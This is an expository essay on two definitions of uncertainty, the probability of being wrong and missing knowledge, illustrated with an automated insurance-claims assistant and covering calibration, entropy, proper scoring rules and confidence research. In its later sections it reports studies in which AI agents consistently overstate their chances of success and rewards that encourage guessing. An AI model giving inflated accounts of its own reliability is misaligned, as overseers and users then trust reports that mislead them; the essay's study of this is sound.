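# Two definitions of uncertainty: the probability of being wrong, and what is unknown when deciding

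## The two definitions and a case to compare them

In the study of decisions, "uncertainty" can mean either the probability that a decision is wrong or that the person or machine deciding does not know something relevant to the decision. Philosophers, psychologists, statisticians and engineers use both meanings, often without saying when they switch. This usually does little harm, because people who know less also tend to be wrong more often. But the two don't always go together, as an example from insurance shows.

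Suppose an insurer runs an automated assistant that reads the file on each claim and answers "pay" or "refuse". Each answer comes with a probability that it is right. Three claims are due on the same day.

| Claim | Probability that the answer is right | What anyone could still learn before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Nothing; the file is complete |
| B | 70% | One missing document would settle the matter |
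| C | 95% | One missing document would settle the matter |

Under the error-probability definition, someone is uncertain if their chosen answer has a substantial probability of being wrong. Under the missing-knowledge definition, someone is uncertain if they lack knowledge relevant to the decision when they make it.

If uncertainty means the probability of being wrong, the assistant is equally uncertain about A and B, at 30% each, and far less uncertain about C, at 5%. If it means lacking knowledge that someone could still obtain before the deadline, the assistant is uncertain about B and C, which each lack a document, but not about A, where no letter or phone call could supply anything missing. The second definition separates A from B only because it is limited to knowledge that someone could obtain in time. If all missing knowledge counted, the assistant would be uncertain about A as well,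 because it does not know whether claim A is valid.

### Probability, evidence and calibration

The 70% can be a credence, which is a degree of belief, or a frequency, which is the share of cases in some group that turn out a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is 80% confident in something as having a credence of 0.8 in it.

Frequencies are hard to apply to single cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Claim A is likewise either valid or not. If 70% is a frequency, it must describe a group of claims that resemble A, and somebody has to choose that group. Philosophers call the group the reference class, and the frequency usually depends on which one is chosen. For example,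 the frequency among water-damage claims may differ from the frequency among claims from old houses.

Credences change as evidence comes in. Suppose the assistant is considering an insurance claim for a wet ceiling with three possible causes. It starts with credences of 56% for a burst pipe, which the policy covers, and 24% for a slow leak and 20% for a flood, neither of which the policy covers. Then a weather record rules out the flood. Conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on evidence, sets the credence of every excluded possibility to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. Here the factor is 1/0.8, so the burst pipe rises to 70% and the slow leak to 30%. Their ratio stays at 7 to 3, as it should, because the weather record has no bearing on which of those two is true.

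The credences before the evidence are the prior, and the credences afterwards are the posterior. The posterior assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. If the assistant now answers "pay", its confidence is the single probability that this answer is right, which is 70%. Bayesians have long disagreed about where the prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also require, for instance, that credence be spread evenly across possibilities unless there is a reason to favour one. Two assistants with the same file could therefore start from different priors and report different confidence, even if both calculate correctly.

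Credences are calibrated when they match frequencies. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that the probability a person gives to a yellow toadstool being unwholesome should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, apply the same standard to a system that looks for disease in eye scans. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80% probability of disease show a diseased retina. An overconfident system is right less often than its probabilities imply, and an underconfident one is right more often.

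Calibration is hard to achieve in practice. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested agents on five sets of shopping, household and website tasks. An agent here is a program in which a language model takes a series of actions. With GPT-5.1 as the model, the agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate in every set, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the tasks and the prompt.

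Even if the assistant were perfectly calibrated, its probabilities would not distinguish A from B. If it gave 70% for a thousand claims, half with complete files and half with a document missing, and 700 of its answers were right, it would be calibrated at that level. Nobody could tell from the 70% which files were incomplete.

### Entropy

Entropy, a measure from information theory, depends on the whole probability distribution, whereas confidence concerns only one answer. Entropy is low when a few possibilities have most of the probability and high when the probability is spread across many. In bits, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possibility.

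If the damage in a claim has four possible causes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the logarithms contribute 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375, or 1.75 bits. This is also the average number of yes-or-no questions an investigator would need to find the cause by asking about the most likely one first. Four equally likely causes would give 2 bits, the maximum for four possibilities, and a cause known for certain would give zero. With two possibilities, the maximum is 1 bit.

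Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty, but it suits some decisions better than others. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) measures uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. This expected loss is the entropy when a forecaster states probabilities and is scored by logarithmic loss, and the variance when someone estimates a single number and is scored by squared error. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore have good reason to measure their uncertainty differently if they face different decisions.

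### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

In April 2011 Barack Obama had to decide whether to order a raid on a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. He later called bin Laden's presence "a 55/45 situation". The raid could also fail by chance, for example because of a mechanical fault. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, use the episode to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge about a fact, such as whether bin Laden was in the compound. Aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty comes from events that vary unpredictably from one occasion to the next, as the raid would if it were run many times, succeeding on some nights and failing on others.

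People seem to make this distinction without being taught. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six had to catch a coloured block by placing trays under two doors, one for each colour. When nobody had yet drawn the block, most children covered both doors. When the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most guessed the colour and covered only that door. The children had the same information about the colour in both versions. Adults make a similar distinction in speech, saying "I am 90% sure" when they lack knowledge and "there's a 90% chance" when the outcome depends on luck.

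A second way of distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty has become common in engineering and machine learning. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and aleatoric if not. The two criteria classify claim A differently. Whether a pipe burst last month is a matter of fact, as bin Laden's whereabouts were, so the uncertainty is epistemic if the criterion is missing knowledge. But nobody can reduce it before the deadline, so it is aleatoric if the criterion is reducibility. Claim B is epistemic by both criteria.

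Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, find the same difficulty in chatbots. When a user leaves out a detail, the uncertainty is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but reducible if the chatbot can ask a question. They also show that researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is even in a toy case. Suppose a system has narrowed its models of the world to two, and the answer is certainly yes in one and certainly no in the other. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree will call it maximal, while those who measure it by how many models remain will call it close to zero. Claim B is much like this case, since the missing document will show whether the assistant's answer is right.

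### Words with more than one meaning

Writers also use "confidence", "certainty" and "uncertainty" in different senses. Rudner and Toner want a system's "predictive uncertainty" to match the probability that its prediction is incorrect, which is the error-probability definition. Fox and Ulkumen treat confidence as a natural measure of how much a person knows about a subject, so someone can be highly confident about football and still give the stronger team only a 60% chance. *Confidence over Time* (2026) and *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) both warn that writers on language models use "confidence" and "uncertainty" interchangeably although the concepts differ. The second paper gives the example of naming the capital of France, where uncertainty depends on the probabilities of Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and every other plausible answer, while confidence is the probability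 of Paris alone. It still treats the two words as opposites, because listing every possible answer is not feasible for its purpose.

From here on, "confidence" means the probability that the chosen answer is correct given the evidence, which is one minus the error probability. "Credence" means a degree of belief in any claim. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more knowledge could not remove. If a deadline limits what can be learned, the description of the uncertainty includes that deadline. "Uncertain" on its own has the meaning given by whichever of the two definitions is under discussion.

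### What the choice changes in practice

The choice of definition changes very little for an assistant that must answer every claim on the spot. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) notes that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide now. The assistant would give the more likely answer on both A and B. The definitions lead to different actions once the assistant can do something else, such as tell its users what is wrong, request a document or hand the claim to a person.

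An employee who sees "70%" beside both A and B learns how often to expect an error, but not that one phone call would remove the doubt in B. Much recent work on AI agents criticizes single scores for this reason. According to *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), a confidence score can show that an output is risky, but often cannot show why or which remedy fits. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that may be unsure which object a phrase refers to, or whether an action will have the intended effect. The robot should ask about the phrase and look again to check the effect, but a single number for both doubts doesn't show which response is needed. Kirchhof and colleagues prefer an explanation in words for a human reader, but accept that a number is simpler when another program has to apply a threshold.

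Matsnev had agents report two figures instead of one, their confidence in the next action and how far the user's request left out something important. The agents had to ask the user whenever the second figure reached 0.5. In half of the tasks, Matsnev had deleted a detail, such as a product's colour or the place where a household object belonged. Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of their questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests that they caught. Averaged over five language models, these agents' F1 score on the household tasks was 73% higher than that of agents with a basic single confidence score.

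That is a large gain, though part of it may come from the explicit rule to ask, since the single-score agents could ask but didn't have to. On the shopping tasks, the two-figure agents still averaged an F1 of only about 0.46 out of 1. Across all the tests, they completed 27.0% of tasks, compared with 28.6% for agents with the basic single score, so the extra reporting may have distracted them a little.

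The choice of definition also affects which cases reach a person. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) reviewed a core of 120 papers to examine when people should trust an agent and when it should defer, ask or stop. They consider a single score too coarse for deciding this, and the three claims show one reason. An insurer that sends an employee every claim with confidence below 80% will send A and B and leave C to the assistant. An insurer that sends every claim with an obtainable document missing will send B and C and leave A to the assistant. Claim A's file is complete, so the employee might judge it better but would have no new facts to add. On claim C the employee could obtain a new fact, although the assistant's answer was very probably right already.

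## Confidence as the probability of being correct

Neuroscience supplies an exact version of the error-probability definition. In 2016 Alexandre Pouget, Jan Drugowitsch and Adam Kepecs argued that researchers used "confidence" and "certainty" interchangeably and should stop. They proposed that confidence is the probability that a choice is correct given the evidence:

confidence = p(z = k | d = k, evidence)

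In the formula, z is the true state of the world, d is the decision, k is the option the decision-maker picked, and the vertical bar means "given". For the insurance assistant, z is whether a claim is valid and d is the answer "pay" or "refuse", so the formula gives the 70% for claims A and B. The three neuroscientists reserved the word "certainty" for all the other probability distributions in a decision-maker's head.

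### A choice made while driving at night

In their example, someone is driving on an unlit road with dim headlights when the car in front brakes suddenly, and the driver must veer left or right. The driver's eyes register how the scene flows past, and the inner ear registers acceleration. Both senses are noisy, so the brain cannot determine the exact angle θ of the driver's heading relative to the car ahead.

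Each sense makes some headings more probable than others. Bayes' theorem combines the evidence from both senses with the driver's prior expectations into one posterior over θ. If positive angles mean that left is the better way to veer, the probability that left is better is the sum of the posterior over all positive angles. If that sum is 80%, a driver who veers left has a confidence of 80%, and one who veers right by mistake on the same evidence has a confidence of 20%.

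The two drivers have the same evidence and the same posterior but differ in confidence, so confidence exists only once there is a choice. Certainty about the heading depends on how narrow the distribution over θ is, and the driver has it before deciding anything. A driver also has several certainties at once, such as one for the heading judged by eye and another for the heading judged by inner ear, but only one confidence per decision.

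The choice can be unspoken. Someone who says how confident they are that Nigeria is the most populous country in Africa has chosen that statement over its denial and is judging how likely the choice is to be correct.

### What a single number is enough for

Confidence reduces the posterior to one number, the probability that the chosen answer is correct. Pouget and his colleagues defended this summary by pointing to tasks that require no other information from the posterior. For example, a person betting on their own answer should stake more when it is more likely to be right, regardless of how the remaining probability divides among the rejected options.

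In a similar task, rats chose between options based on a smell, and a reward for a correct choice arrived after a random delay. The rats could give up at any time, so a long wait made sense only if the choice was probably right. When experimenters inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats told smells apart as well as before but no longer waited in proportion to their confidence.

The authors conceded that one number is not enough when new evidence arrives about a choice already made. Suppose the assistant names "burst pipe" as the cause of damage in two claims, with 60% confidence each time. In the first file, the remaining probability is 30% for a slow leak and 10% for a flood. In the second, it is 10% for a leak and 30% for a flood. A weather record then rules out a flood in both. Confidence rises to 67% in the first file (60/90) and to 86% in the second (60/70). An assistant that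 had stored only the two 60% figures could not calculate these new values. Confidence therefore suits a decision about to become final better than one that may be reopened. The authors suggested that a brain might still update confidence alone when the full posterior requires too much computation, but they called the idea speculative.

### Estimates of a quantity

The formula doesn't work when the answer is a point on a continuous scale. If the assistant estimates that repairs will cost $4,000, the probability that the cost is exactly $4,000, to any number of decimal places, is zero. The formula would therefore give every such estimate zero confidence, however good it was.

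The usual fix is to put an interval around the estimate that contains the true value with a fixed probability, such as 95%. If the assistant's posterior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of $500, the interval runs from about $3,020 to $4,980. But once the probability is fixed, the interval's width depends only on the spread of the posterior, which Pouget and his co-authors called certainty. They acknowledged that confidence and certainty are easy to confuse here, but maintained that they differ because confidence belongs to an estimate someone has committed to.

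Other researchers define confidence without reference to correctness. *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, a study of people who estimate a changing probability, treats confidence as precision, meaning one divided by the variance. Confidence in a yes-or-no answer can be checked against whether the answer was correct, but the study had to compare people's confidence with the precision that an ideal reasoner would have reached from the same observations.

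### Scoring stated confidence

Nobody can check a stated 70% against one answer, but many answers together allow a test. Researchers mostly use three measures.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 50–59% and 60–69%. For each bin, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. An ECE of zero is best. Researchers choose the number of bins; *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), for example, uses ten.

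AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and the maximum of 1 means that every correct answer received higher confidence than every wrong one.

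The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

Suppose the assistant answers 20 claims and gets 14 right: nine of the ten simple ones and five of the ten difficult ones. The table shows the scores for three ways of stating confidence in these answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
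|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% for simple claims, 50% for difficult ones | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 100% for simple claims, 80% for difficult ones | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

ECE is the same for the first two rows, although the confidence values in the first don't help identify which answers to doubt. AUROC is the same for the second and third rows because it depends only on the order of the values. The Brier score differs across all three, and is slightly worse for the inflated values in the third row than for the uninformative 70% in the first.

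Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, found a more extreme version of this in a real agent. On 201 runs of a test for conversational agents, a language model nearly always put its chance of success at 90%, 95% or 100%. They recalibrated these figures by fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual results. Recalibration changed AUROC by only 0.01, but it brought a 5.67-unit improvement in a version of the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Before recalibration, the agent's figures scored far worse on this second measure than always predicting the average success rate, and afterwards they scored only 0.008 better. The agent's confidence contained almost no information about which runs would succeed, and recalibration could not add any.

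### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A forecaster who knows how the scoring works might try to improve their score by stating probabilities they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives a worse expected score.

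The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose someone's credence that an answer is right is q, and they state p. By their own lights, the penalty will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability p, and the squared term is zero only when p equals the credence q, so an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. With a credence of 70%, reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, and claiming 100% has one of 0.30. Using the plain distance between p and y as the penalty would reward exaggeration, though the rule looks just as reasonable. The expected penalty would then be 0.42 for the honest 70% and only 0.30 for the false 100%.

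The rule ensures only that the forecaster is honest. The remaining penalty, q(1 − q), falls only when their credence moves closer to 0 or 1, and the forecaster needs better evidence to move it there and keep it accurate.

Developers can use the same property in training. Language models often learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a reward based only on correctness does not penalize guessing and often worsens calibration. The paper adds a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to this reward, and proves that the combined reward favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated.

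If a right answer earns 1 point and the Brier penalty is subtracted, an answer with probability q of being right and an honestly stated confidence of q earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the two aims do not conflict. The proof covers only scoring rules that limit the penalty, which the logarithmic score does not. With natural logarithms, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero.

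### Whether people report this probability

Psychologists have tested whether human confidence ratings follow the formula. With only two options, several theories make the same prediction, because the probability of one option fixes the probability of the other. Li and Ma (2020) therefore used three options in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*. Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots and one black dot. The clouds represented groups of people seen from above, each group in its own shirt colour, and the black dot represented a person from one of the groups. Participants judged which group the person belonged to, then rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

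The researchers compared three models. In the first, confidence depends on the probability of the chosen group, as in the formula. In the second, it depends on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely groups. In the third, confidence is higher when the entropy of the whole posterior is lower. Consider two black dots, one with probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% for the three groups and the other with 50%, 25% and 25%. The first model gives them equal confidence. The gap model gives the second dot more, since its lead is 25 points instead of 5. The entropy model gives the first dot more, since its entropy is 1.23 bits instead of 1.5.

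The gap model fitted best in all three experiments, which had 13, 11 and 11 participants. On a standard measure of fit, its score was better than the formula's by 391, 541 and 100 points, and better than entropy's by more than 1,000 each time. In the third experiment participants learned the right answer after every trial, so lack of feedback does not explain the result. Li and Ma suggest that people know their own estimates of probability are rough. Their confidence ratings may then express the probability that they picked the best available option, which falls when another option is almost as probable, even if the probability of being correct stays the same.

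People also differ in what their confidence reflects. In *The idiosyncratic nature of confidence*, Navajas, Hindocha and colleagues asked healthy adults to make decisions from noisy visual or numerical evidence. Most participants' confidence reflected the probability of being correct. In about half of the participants, it also reflected Fisher information, which measures how precisely the evidence determines the quantity being judged. For the average of several readings, Fisher information rises with the number of readings and falls with their scatter. If someone must judge whether a sequence of numbers averages above zero, a sequence with a high average and wide scatter can give the same probability of being correct as one with a lower average and less scatter, but the second carries more Fisher information. These participants' confidence reports included what Pouget and his co-authors call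 certainty, and the way each person combined the two was stable over weeks.

*Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments* describes a similar split between confidence and accuracy. Observers judged the direction of moving patterns and were equally accurate when the signal was weak but consistent and when it was strong but variable. They still felt more confident in one condition than the other, though which condition depended on the observer.

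The formula has problems even with two options. In *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) had people judge whether a striped patch tilted left or right at three levels of difficulty. The same strength of sensory evidence implies a different probability of being right at each level. In the paper's illustration, that probability is about 62% on a hard trial and 88% on an easy one. People who report this probability as their confidence should therefore need stronger evidence on hard trials to give a high rating.

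In three experiments with 20 people each, participants mostly did not rate their confidence as the probability of being correct. In the last experiment, the difficulty stayed fixed for 120 trials at a time and participants got feedback after every answer, but models in which ratings depend directly on the strength of the evidence still fitted better than models based on that probability. In the second half of that experiment, ratings moved towards the pattern the probability models predict, so practice may help.

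Pouget and his co-authors were proposing how to use the word "confidence", so none of this refutes the formula as a definition. But it is evidence against treating a person's rating as a measurement of the quantity they defined. Ratings can still serve as a rough stand-in for that quantity, as Xue and colleagues point out.

### Whether AI agents report it accurately

AI agents can state a percentage outright, which makes them easier to test. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define a quantity called P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

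P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

I is the information available at the time. Agents built on three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) were given 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it.

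The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, during it, and after the first agent had produced a patch (a proposed change to the code). In another variant, they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate on reviewing the patch | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
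|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Only the estimates on a finished patch are confidence in Pouget's sense, because before the work there is no answer that could be right or wrong. An estimate made before the work is a forecast of the agent's own performance. For all three models, the forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better than the reviewers' estimates did, even though the reviewers had seen the patch. The AUROCs were 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 for the forecasts and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 for the reviews. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from how hard the task is.

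The instruction to look for bugs gave the best Brier scores (0.31, 0.51 and 0.26), but all three are worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering 50%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so it did not help the reviewer tell them apart. With the other two models, estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

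Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The drop was slightly larger in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed.

Later models show the same bias. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The strongest model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The weakest, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points. Capable models still have this bias. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the questions correctly, but it overstated its reliability at every step.

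Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each one, but it solved only nine (10%). The selection probably exaggerates this gap, because choosing problems that a model rates as solvable favors the ones it overrates. The estimates were inaccurate overall (Brier score 0.351), but problems the model solved tended to have higher estimates than those it didn't (AUROC 0.71). It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problem to try first,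 but not to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

Overconfidence matters most when an agent acts on its own estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models made roughly rational decisions given their estimated chances of success, but that the decisions were poor because those estimates were too high. Some models lowered their estimates after failing and made much better decisions as a result, while others did not.

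## Uncertainty as what is unknown when the decision is made

Someone can lack knowledge while they are still choosing an answer, but confidence, in Pouget's sense, exists only once they have chosen. Engineers, management theorists and psychologists have all defined uncertainty as missing knowledge, but they don't all count the same things as missing.

### Missing information in bits

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon wanted to measure "how uncertain we are of the outcome" when we know only the probabilities of a set of events. He required the measure to change continuously with the probabilities, to rise with the number of possibilities when all are equally likely, and to give the same total when one choice is split into two stages.

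For example, suppose a wet ceiling has a 1/2 probability of coming from a burst pipe, 1/3 from a slow leak and 1/6 from a flood. An investigator could first ask whether a pipe burst. Yes and no are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the answer is no, which happens half the time, the probabilities become 2/3 for a leak and 1/3 for a flood, leaving 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The total is 1 + 0.92/2, or 1.46 bits, the same as when the uncertainty is calculated directly from the three original probabilities. Shannon proved that only the entropy formula, up to a choice of unit, meets all three requirements.

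He then used entropy to define missing information. Suppose a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second, and noise flips 1% of them. It is tempting to subtract the ten errors and say that 990 bits a second get through. Shannon rejected this because the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong. The missing information is the entropy that remains once the signal has arrived:

−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) = 0.081 bits per digit

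That comes to 81 bits a second, so only 919 get through. If noise flipped half the digits, Shannon's measure would give a rate of zero, since the recipient could do equally well by tossing a coin, whereas subtracting the errors would still give 500 bits a second.

He also considered an observer who sees both the original message and the received one, and sends corrections to the recipient over a second line. He showed that the recipient can fix nearly all the errors if the second line has a capacity of 81 bits a second, but not if it has less. Even a recipient who knows that the error probability is exactly 1% can't correct any digits without learning where the errors are.

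### The gap between what a task requires and what people know

In the 1970s the organization theorist Jay Galbraith defined uncertainty for a particular task. It is the difference between the amount of information "required to perform the task" and the amount "already possessed by the organization":

uncertainty = information required − information possessed

Galbraith used this gap to explain why organizations take different forms. Standing rules are enough for routine work, but a firm that keeps facing new questions in its work needs ways to handle more information, such as formal reporting systems, task forces or staff who liaise between departments.

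Because the definition refers to a task, it excludes ignorance that doesn't affect the task. An insurer may know almost nothing about a claimant's life and still have all it needs to settle a claim. Uncertainty can also shrink without anyone learning anything. If the insurer decides to pay every claim under $500, it no longer needs to know what caused those claims.

In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, Daft and Lengel (1986) pointed out that this view assumes people can ask questions and get answers, as in the game of twenty questions. A manager can survey clerical staff to learn why they keep leaving, but one deciding whether to buy another company may find no data that settle the matter, and colleagues may disagree about what problem the purchase would solve.

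They call this second condition equivocality, when a situation has several conflicting interpretations. In their terms, uncertainty means not knowing a variable's value, while equivocality means not knowing whether the variable exists. An employee who doesn't know when a pipe burst faces uncertainty, but one who hasn't realized that the date could matter faces equivocality, and more data may only add to the confusion.

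### What officers lacked, and what they did about it

In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) examined how people describe uncertainty when nobody defines it for them. They asked 102 students at the Israeli military's staff college, which mostly trains male officers, to write about a decision they had made under uncertainty. The students wrote their accounts before their course in decision-making began. Lipshitz and Strauss found 122 instances of uncertainty in the accounts and classified each by its source and by the first thing the student did about it.

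| First response | Lack of information | Inadequate understanding | Conflict between options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought information or advice, or followed standard procedure | 7 | 20 | 3 |
| Reasoned from assumptions | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| Prepared for bad outcomes | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Weighed pros and cons | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Ignored the doubt, followed intuition or gambled | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 54 | 32 |

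Inadequate understanding was the largest category. In most of these instances, the officer had information that supported more than one interpretation, much as Daft and Lengel would expect. Lack of information accounts for 30% of the instances in the table, but about 21% in the paper's discussion.

The officers responded differently depending on what they lacked, and chance would not easily explain the differences. Those who did not understand the situation most often tried to learn more or turned to advice or procedure. Those who lacked information most often made assumptions that they were ready to withdraw. Information is often unavailable in the field, which may explain why the officers who lacked it did not more often look for it. No officer put a number on the uncertainty in any of the accounts.

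Lipshitz and Strauss concluded that how people cope depends more on the kind of uncertainty than on its amount. Their evidence that the kind matters is stronger than their evidence that it matters more than the amount, because they didn't measure how strong each doubt was. The accounts were also given from memory, some cells in the table contain very few cases, and officers may have been reluctant to admit that they gambled.

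Their definition of uncertainty, "a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action", differs from Galbraith's in two ways. It includes conflict between options, where an officer may have all the facts about both but find them equally attractive. It also excludes people who know very little but act without hesitation, whom Galbraith's definition would count as uncertain however sure they felt.

### Missing facts and chance in ordinary speech

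People often speak of missing knowledge and chance differently, as in "90% sure" and "a 90% chance". Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, limit epistemic uncertainty to matters that are "in principle, knowable". They searched two years of *New York Times* articles and found that speakers tended to use words such as "sure" and "confident" for knowable matters, and "chance" and "likely" for random ones. Listeners inferred that speakers who used the language of confidence were reasoning about the particular case, and that those who used the language of chance were reasoning from how often such things happen.

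One example connects the two definitions. Someone who says they are 90% sure that Ankara is the capital of Turkey is describing a gap in their knowledge of geography. If they say there is a 90% chance they answered correctly, they mean that they are usually right when they feel this sure. This second statement is about the probability of error, but it reflects the same gap in knowledge.

Fox and Ulkumen would measure uncertainty from missing knowledge by asking people how knowledgeable they feel. For uncertainty from chance, they use the entropy of people's probabilities, which is the formula Shannon used for missing information. The formula can measure both chance and missing information because it depends only on the probabilities. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit both before it is tossed and after it has landed but is still hidden.

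But people don't treat those two coins alike. Fox and Ulkumen cite experiments in which people preferred to guess the roll of a die before the throw than after it, although they had the same information in both cases. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* reports that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 for events they consider more knowable, even for basketball games where people agreed on how the teams compared. Two people with the same evidence may therefore state different levels of confidence because one thinks the result depends more on luck.

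The two kinds of uncertainty are less separate than Fox and Ulkumen proposed when they treated them as independent. *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty* found that how much people perceived of one kind was strongly correlated with how much they perceived of the other, in a study of 185 people. Learning about the options by trying them was associated with lower ratings of both kinds, even though learning should not affect pure chance.

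### A broad and a narrow version

This definition has two versions, which differ on whether chance counts as missing knowledge. On the broad version, a person is uncertain if they don't know something relevant, including how a chance event will turn out. On the narrow version, they are uncertain only if they don't know something relevant that someone could still find out before acting. A gambler betting on a fair coin before the toss is uncertain on the broad version but not on the narrow one, because no one could find out the result before the bet.

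Shannon entropy can express both versions for the three insurance claims. The broad version corresponds to the entropy of whether the assistant's answer is right, and the narrow version to the part of that entropy that obtainable documents would remove.

| Claim | Entropy now | Entropy after all obtainable documents arrive | Removable entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| B | 0.88 bits | 0 | 0.88 bits |
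| C | 0.29 bits | 0 | 0.29 bits |

A and B tie in the second column, as they do when uncertainty means the probability of being wrong. They differ in the last column, where A has nothing left to find out and B has the most.

Ülkümen and colleagues' phrase "in principle, knowable" falls between the two versions. It excludes the coin toss but includes the cause of the damage in claim A. Galbraith's formula requires that someone can obtain the missing information only if we add the assumption Daft and Lengel identified, that questions have answers that can be found.

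### Four things to specify

Someone who calls claim B uncertain has to specify who lacks the knowledge, which decision it bears on, how someone could get it, and by when. Suppose the missing document is a plumber's report on the cause of the damage, and the insurer must decide by five o'clock. Changing any one of these details can change whether claim B counts as uncertain.

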